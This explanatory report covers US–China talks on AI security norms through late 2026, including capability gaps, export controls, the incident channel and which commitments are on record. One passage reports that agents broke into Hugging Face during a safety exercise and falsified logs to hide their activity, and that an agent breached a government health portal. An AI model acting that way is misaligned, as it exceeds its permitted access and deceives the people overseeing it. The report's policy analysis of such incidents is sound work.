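# US–China talks on AI security norms, and whether either side can trust the other to keep them

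## What is an AI security norm, and why would two rivals want one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) security norm is a shared rule of conduct for states on building, testing, using or guarding advanced AI, usually without legal force. The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, and each government treats a lead in it as an advantage over the other. In September 2026 they nonetheless set up official talks on AI's dangers, called the AI Dialogue, and agreed to establish an incident channel through which they would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Such talks are more likely to produce norms than binding law.

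### The technology, and who leads in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, in early December 2026. Most frontier models are closed: users reach them through a website or a programming interface, so the company can refuse a request or cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its maker has published its weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves). Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, is open-weight. The maker of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or enforce safeguards on them, and some of these models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese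 company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or sensitive areas of biology that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military ends, or both defensive and offensive ones. Advanced AI models are dual-use because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or to break in. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. It turned those fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

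American models are ahead by three to seven months on the latest figures. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier, according to a calculation by the engineer Sebastian Raschka in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts the usual Chinese lag at around six months. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in hacking skill for open-weight models in October.

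Other measures give different results. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, a record low, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top models as almost completely closed. A few points on a test can take months to make up, so these findings conflict less with the other estimates than they seem to. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, reported in the spring that China was falling further behind, with DeepSeek V4 Pro trailing by about eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared that report with an independent index, which showed that the gap had held fairly steady.

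The choice of skill to test also matters. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gave models known software flaws and measured how far each got toward a working attack. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

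The American lead in computing power is much larger. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an Epoch AI estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad, help preserve this lead. Here they apply mainly to AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies had gotten around these controls by renting American chips in foreign data centers. A rule the US Commerce Department released in November 2026 therefore requires a license when a data center anywhere in the world offers a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already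 installed abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way.

Chinese developers stay within months of American rivals that have far more chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by putting many questions to it and training its own model on the answers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute puts the American advantage in computing power for training at about sixteen to one. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns". The Chinese government rejected the charge as groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

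### Norms, treaties and smaller steps

Before 2026, the two governments had agreed on only one AI security norm at the highest level. In Peru in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this short rule can be interpreted in different ways. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Command and control normally includes warning systems and communications, so this broader rule would ban software that the agreed principle allows, such as a program that sorts radar signals for an officer.

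A treaty binds its parties under international law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to which both countries belong, bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

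A confidence-building measure is a much less demanding step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other but does not limit arms. The incident channel would be one, since a state can report an accident without giving up any models or chips.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, count nuclear material. AI has few equivalents so far, but technology that could help is beginning to appear. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Nvidia did this to make smuggling harder, and a chip's location reveals nothing about the model running on it, but a future agreement on large data centers could use the same technology.

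Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks among experts and former officials Track 2. The AI Dialogue is Track 1. Track 2 meetings, which think tanks and universities usually host, let people try out ideas without committing any government to them. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* describes an earlier case. Direct contact between the two militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, recalls that the Americans first raised ideas about the level and topics of renewed contact in Track 2, then took them into official negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks in 2023. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, also credits years of quiet Track 2 work for the 2024 nuclear principle.

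### Four kinds of norm

Proposed AI security norms fall into four kinds, depending on what they would have a state do: norms on military use, spread, development and communication.

Military-use norms govern a state's own armed forces. They usually reserve decisions for humans, as the nuclear principle of 2024 does. The two governments give up little by accepting such a norm where neither wants to hand the decision to a machine anyway. They would give up more with weapons that depend on speed, because waiting for a human decision would slow the weapons down.

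Spread norms would have each state keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, for instance by guarding weights against theft or holding back a model that is too good at hacking. Tom Uren doubts that this can still work. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he takes a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to mean that nobody can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users any longer. The measurements support a milder conclusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Holding back a closed model therefore gives defenders some months to repair their systems, and a spread norm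 that left out open weights could give them little more. A norm that included open weights would restrict China more, because its leading companies commonly publish their weights. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has argued for opening the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible.

Development norms apply earlier, while a company is still building or testing a model. The lighter norm is to test models before release. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares this to crash tests for cars, but concedes that AI tests are new and mostly unstandardized, and that models, unlike cars, change after they go on sale. Singer wants the two countries to compare how they organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix it. Singer would keep some things private, including the prompts that extract sensitive data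 from a model and any specialist biology knowledge that developers feed into one.

The heavier version limits training itself, and the capability gap is an obstacle to that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical, since Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China's progress whatever the benchmarks show. If that is right, a wider lead would not by itself make a limit on training acceptable to Americans. The idea is also unpopular in China, where a call by American AI companies in September for a global agreement to slow frontier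 development was poorly received.

Communication norms require each state to warn the other of incidents. They are the easiest to accept because they leave both sides free to build what they like, but someone still has to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. To learn of such events, each government would first need to require its own companies to report them.

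### What both sides stand to lose

Something close to Triolo's example has already happened. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Had the portal been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen American software hiding its activity inside a government system, and they could not have told from the traffic that no American had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was underway. Such an accident can hurt both countries, because the damage can be followed by retaliation.

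The two governments have a common interest in stopping criminals from stealing either side's AI models, because a criminal group can use a stolen model to attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. They have no such common interest when one government steals the other's model, because one gains and the other loses.

Neither government can remove these dangers alone, because each has authority over only some of the leading laboratories. American officials can test OpenAI's models before release but cannot stop Z.ai from publishing its models' weights, and Chinese officials have the reverse problem.

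The two governments rank the dangers differently, however. American officials worry most about cyber vulnerabilities and losing control of AI systems, while Chinese officials give more weight to regime stability and making their own hardware. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) summarizes an article that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026. Chen warned of political rumors spread with faked video, a danger the two governments are unlikely to agree on. Their concerns overlap most on hacking. Chen also named Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, which is nearly the same as the American worry about Chinese open-weight models.

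### Three things that people call trust

A common interest in avoiding harm does not guarantee that either side will keep a promise. Discussions of whether the two sides "trust" each other often confuse three things: belief in the other's good will, the expectation that the other will keep a promise because doing so serves its own interest, and the ability to detect a breach. The third depends on evidence rather than on either side's opinion of the other.

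They do not always occur together. If both governments promised to report escaped agents, an American official might think the Chinese government hostile and still expect a warning, because a government that stays silent risks having its accident mistaken for an attack. The official might also have some chance of noticing a broken promise, if the agents left traces in American networks. Governments may well keep the nuclear principle out of self-interest, since few leaders would want a machine to start a war for them, but an outsider can hardly tell whether software inside a command bunker has taken over part of the decision.

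Two people who commented on the September talks meant different kinds of trust, so they disagree less than it seems. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that an alert system needs no prior strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Sun was speaking of a warning that the sender has its own reasons to give, while Chen was looking ahead to harder subjects, distillation and the use of AI in weapons, where a government may gain by breaking its word.

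## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have never issued a joint text of their own on AI security. What they have agreed since 2023 is recorded in readouts (one government's summary of a meeting), fact sheets and remarks to reporters. Neither government needs the other's approval for these, so their accounts of the same meeting can differ. A promise that both governments wrote down is better evidence of an agreement than one that a single official mentioned on television.

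### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, but set no limit on what either country could build. Li Yan (2026), in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, treats that summit as the origin of the present AI Dialogue and the September 2026 agreement as its continuation, while American officials now call the dialogue new. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank.

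The foreign ministers turned the Woodside agreement into a formal mechanism on April 26, 2024. Delegations led by China's Foreign Ministry and by the US National Security Council and State Department met in Geneva on May 14. They never met again, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部*.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement, in which both presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks and "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary of the meeting echoed this, so both governments have put the principle in writing.

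The sentence on nuclear weapons reserves only one decision for people and does not cover warning systems. In it, the two governments affirmed a need but did not promise to act on it. Neither committed to changing a procedure or to describing its own launch arrangements to the other. The second sentence, on prudence, is too general for either government to break.

It is unclear how much the Geneva session contributed to the Lima statement. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the session with producing the statement, but Asia Financial noted that observers at the time did not believe the Geneva talks had touched on nuclear decisions. The unofficial meetings that Jack Shanahan credits are at least as likely a source.

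### The gap, and the Beijing summit of May 2026

The two governments held no formal talks on AI's risks between May 2024 and September 2026, a period during which President Donald Trump succeeded Biden. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and named AI as a field with good prospects for cooperation, according to World Journal. This did not commit them to anything specific. No one built on the Lima principle either, and in May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was still proposing that the two countries work out detailed operating rules for it and bring in other nuclear powers.

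Some of the pressure to resume talks came from Chinese scholars and former officials. AI Safety China records that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January 2026 for a revival of the official dialogue. In February Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Anthropic also added to the pressure by withholding a new model, Mythos, from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, which drew attention to the danger shortly before Trump went to Beijing.

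On May 14, the second day of Trump's three-day visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Bessent on the main purpose, which is "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Bessent also ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements.

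The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated May 17, does not mention AI. It lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028. It also announces two new bodies for managing economic relations, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet also covers Iran's nuclear program and the denuclearization of North Korea, so a purely commercial scope does not explain the omission of AI.

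Beijing made the formal announcement on May 19. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said in response to a reporter's question at a press briefing that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". The Chinese government's website then carried a report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

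Both sides confirmed in May that they would hold talks, but they described them differently. Bessent focused on the danger of powerful models spreading to criminals and terrorists. Guo gave no agenda and spoke of development and governance for the good of humanity. Shortly before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which suggests an interest in safety well beyond who gets hold of a model.

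Bessent said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but China never confirmed this timing. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would be in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The talks began about eighteen weeks after the summit. Neither government had broken a promise, because the only deadline was Bessent's estimate.

### New York, September 20, 2026

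The first session took place on a Sunday evening at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, took part alongside Bessent.

Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), which relays the German broadcaster DW. This is the earliest public version of the incident channel.

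China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also reported the talks, the next day. On September 24, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was the first only under that mechanism, since the two sides had already met in Geneva in 2024. The wording shows that the Chinese government is treating AI as a trade matter for now. The Foreign Ministry led in Geneva, whereas the 2026 talks grew out of tariff negotiations.

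Under that arrangement, the officials who handle AI will also be fighting over tariffs if the trade truce between the two countries collapses. The truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Sun Chenghao had advised in May that the two governments keep disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings, to give the AI talks a better atmosphere.

### Washington, September 24–26, 2026

Xi met Trump at the White House on Thursday, September 24, during a state visit to Washington. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday. Its seventh point is AI.

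The two texts on AI are so similar that officials must have worked from common wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the American passages, so readers can compare the two texts phrase by phrase.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text (Xinhua's English version) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
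| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
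| Terminology | The two countries agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence" | No such point |

The most visible difference is the name. Trump had announced on September 22 that the US government would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because he said "artificial" makes it sound fake. The fact sheet presents this as a joint decision covering "applicable technologies", as quoted in Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. The Chinese Foreign Ministry would neither confirm nor deny this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, and China's own texts have continued to use "AI".

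The dispute over the name matters because "SI" and "AI" do not always mean the same thing. Trump evidently intends them to, since the new term is supposed to replace the old one in all American documents. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the American text did not cover an ordinary agent because it was not "super intelligence". Neither government has published a definition that would rule out this argument.

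The word "incidents" has a similar weakness. In New York, Bessent had spoken of incidents that threaten national security, but both September texts leave the word unqualified. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out on the day that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel and what notice each side would owe the other. The commitment obliges the two governments to set up a line of communication, but it sets no date and does not oblige either to use the line.

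The Chinese list ends with an agreement by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The agreement is outside the numbered points and does not mention AI.

In public, the two presidents described the dialogue's purpose differently. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI* reported that Xi said at the welcoming ceremony that both countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". In the private talks, according to Li Yan, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

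Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On Saturday, after Xi had gone, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, about sharing, "I'm not looking to open it up." He put the American lead at a year or more, while most measurements put it at three to seven months. His remarks are consistent with the fact sheet, which promises only an exchange of views, but they make it unlikely that he understood the dialogue as a first step toward limits on development.

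The Chinese Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun took a broader view on September 28, calling dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI and saying that the United Nations should have the central role in that governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The article also lists topics Bessent had raised for future sessions: AI agents that escape control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Bessent had already voiced the second concern in May, so the American agenda had stayed fairly constant. China had still not published its own agenda.

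### Bessent's speech of November 10

In prepared remarks in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries, that the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that Trump's coming meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

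Bessent's speech raised a new subject, testing. He expected the two sides to share their best methods of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and their ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The September passages on AI do not mention testing. It is the only point in the record that bears on how companies develop models, and it remains one side's stated expectation, since China has published no equivalent.

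It also appears to conflict with Trump's refusal in September to open American AI to China, though the two positions are compatible if the exchange covers testing methods but not the models or their results. Even then, some American officials may not want to share the methods, because a good test for hacking skill shows which skills the testers consider dangerous.

In the speech, given more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent also described the two countries as still establishing the incident channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He warned the audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China".

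### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen, China, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips.

The most ambitious commitment on record comes from this meeting, but it also has the weakest evidence. On November 20, Bessent, back from China, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported all three versions in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

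The two wordings amount to different rules. Both navies have guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. If the software in such a gun counts as SI, using it would break a rule about "any military decisions" but not one about launching "major" operations. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets after an officer ordered the attack wouldn't break the second rule either. Bessent did not say which rule the presidents had accepted, or what makes an operation major.

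"Involved" is also a weaker word than the one in the Lima statement, under which humans must keep *control* of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds, with no time to question it, is involved in the decision but arguably does not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with people, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on what the machine recommends. Liao added that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. American forces value speed for the same reason, so both would feel the pressure Liao describes.

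VOA found that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese readout does mention AI. In the Xinhua version carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention military decisions. It gives Xi's own view of what the two countries should do, and The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) also attributes it to Xi alone. Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September, so the statement is poor evidence that anything new happened in Shenzhen.

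The Chinese account contains a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, with no details, and a plan to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports both and places Bessent at Trump's side during the opening remarks. Bessent was therefore well placed to know what the presidents said, and nothing in the Chinese readout contradicts the story. Trump and Xi probably did agree in conversation that people should stay involved in military decisions. But Beijing has not put the understanding in its own words, so it is unclear what it believes it accepted.

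Trump's own description was looser. He told the American network NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for SI. When asked for details, he acknowledged that "we didn't get into the definition". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the aggregator BigGo Finance, is the source for these remarks. Its headline calls this an agreement, but that is hard to say of guardrails nobody has defined. In remarks at the APEC summit, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". That position leaves little room for the United Nations role that Guo had recommended in September.

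### The session due in November, and Miami

In their September texts, both governments promised another exchange, "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. Neither appears to have announced a separate session of the AI Dialogue that month, and there is no public record of a date, delegate list or readout.

The Shenzhen summit may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times interpreted the fact sheet that way in September, and Bessent's remark that the summit would advance the dialogue is consistent with this. If so, the two governments kept their promise, because the texts do not specify who must take part or for how long. But AI shared an hour in Shenzhen with trade, Taiwan and Iran, so anyone who expected specialists to compare tests would conclude that the exchange did not take place.

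On the trade side of the September agreement, the two governments have shown that they can hold a working meeting and tell the public about it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced this on November 19, along with plans for a working group on agriculture to meet soon. AI officials may have met privately, since AI security calls for more secrecy than trade does. But a secret meeting would do little to reassure the two rivals' publics and armed forces, as the AI dialogue is meant to do.

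Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the December summit of the Group of 20 (G20) major economies. The United States is hosting it at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an AI agenda for the meeting or a date for the next session of the dialogue.

The table sets out what each commitment would require, counting as a breach only conduct that the published wording clearly rules out.

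| Commitment | Form | Published by | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI (Woodside, November 2023) | Leaders' understanding | Both governments | Refusing to meet at all; with no schedule, even the gap after Geneva is hard to call a breach |
| Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Matching written statements | Both governments | Letting a machine decide on nuclear use |
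| Open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Spoken announcements | China's Foreign Ministry, and Bessent on television; absent from the White House fact sheet | Never holding the talks; the New York session fulfilled the promise |
| Hold the next exchange of the AI Dialogue in or by November (Washington, September 2026) | Parallel written texts | Both governments | Holding no exchange by the end of November; whether the Shenzhen summit counts is open |
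| Establish an incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Parallel written texts | Both governments | Refusing to set it up; there is no deadline, and silence about an incident would break no written rule |
| Use the term "super intelligence" (Washington, September 2026) | Written text | The White House only | Saying "AI", as China does |
| Exchange best practices for testing models before release (November 10, 2026) | Expectation in a speech | Bessent only | Nothing; it is not a promise |
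| Keep humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Television interview | Bessent only | Launching a major operation with no human involved; lesser cases depend on which of Bessent's versions applies |
| Have "minimum guardrails" for SI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Television interview | Trump only | Nothing, until someone defines them |

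## Who sits at the table, and do they understand the technology?

The commitments so far are general enough that diplomats could draft them without knowing how a model works. A more precise rule, such as a common test for dangerous models, would need people who can run the test and people with the power to act on the result. In both governments, these are mostly different people. No public record lists a model tester among the delegates to any official session.

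### Geneva, May 2024

Two technology policy officials led the American delegation to the Geneva talks: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Besides the Foreign Ministry, it lists five Chinese bodies:

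- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated, names the same institutions.

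The Americans wanted to talk about the risks of advanced systems. An official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* expected an exchange of views on "the technical risks of AI" and no deliverables, and said the delegation would also raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI. American officials had ruled out technical collaboration in advance and said American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to the Reuters report in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

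The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss those two subjects. It tried to reverse the tightening American limits on technology transfer and proposed joint AI research and development, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). It also wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance.

The meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The only attendee the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, so this may be mainly an American view. But the Chinese readout supports part of it, recording a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC".

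Published assessments conflict on whether the delegates understood the technology. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the September 2026 talks, says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalists staffed the channel.

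Going by the official lists, Singer is right about the people in charge, since Chhabra and Center both worked on technology full time and Yang was a regional diplomat. But Singer's description of the Chinese side is too simple, because four of its six institutions dealt with science, planning, industry or the internet, though they may still have sent staff from their international offices instead of engineers. On the American side, the Commerce Department housed the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), but neither readout shows whether anyone from the institute made the trip. It is therefore unknown how many people in the room had ever tested a frontier model.

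More engineers would probably not have saved the talks, because each government wanted to discuss things that the other did not. Asia Society mainly blames staffing for the fact that the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, and they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Staffing matters more when both governments want a result, as they may now.

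### The expertise–authority gap

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an expertise–authority gap, meaning that in both governments the people who can test models work in different places from the people who can make decisions. It divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions, and no agency in either country performs all of them. The five are technical evaluation (finding out what a model can do), security review (judging what that ability would be worth to a spy, a soldier or a criminal), industrial policy (the effects on companies, chips and investment), diplomacy, and the political decision itself.

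| Body | Main function | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Treasury | Diplomacy, with a route to the political decision | Leads the trade talks; close to the president | Staff for AI; Treasury has not usually been a major player in the field |
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Technical evaluation | The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models | Any power over a model's release |
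| Commerce Department's export control officials | Industrial policy | Legal power over who abroad may buy chips or use some technology | A general mandate to review models |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Security review | Classified knowledge of hacking, both attack and defense | Regular work with AI laboratories on CAISI's scale; as a spy agency, an awkward guest at early talks |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Security review | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Model testing; a remit beyond cybersecurity |
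| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Technical evaluation and security review | Top Secret tests of models for nuclear and radiological risks | A role in the mainly cyber-focused review process |
| State Department | Diplomacy | An arms control bureau responsible for escalation risk and new technology | Model testing; the envoy post that co-led the Geneva talks is gone |
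| **China** | | | |
| CAC | Security review | Clears generative AI services and requires security assessments | A specialist evaluator of frontier risks |
| MIIT | Industrial policy | Technical standards and ties to industry | Authority over security and diplomacy |
| NDRC | Industrial policy | Planning, data centers and growing influence over AI | Technical staff for model safety |
| Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy | Represents China in international AI talks | Rank and budget to direct the other agencies; it relies on outside experts |
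| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Security review | Intelligence, cybercrime enforcement, protection of critical systems | Close links to the institutes that test models |
| CnAISDA | Link to technical evaluation | Connects the main institutions working on frontier risks | Government authority; it does not test models itself |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical evaluation | Its own tests for extreme risks | Formal negotiating authority |

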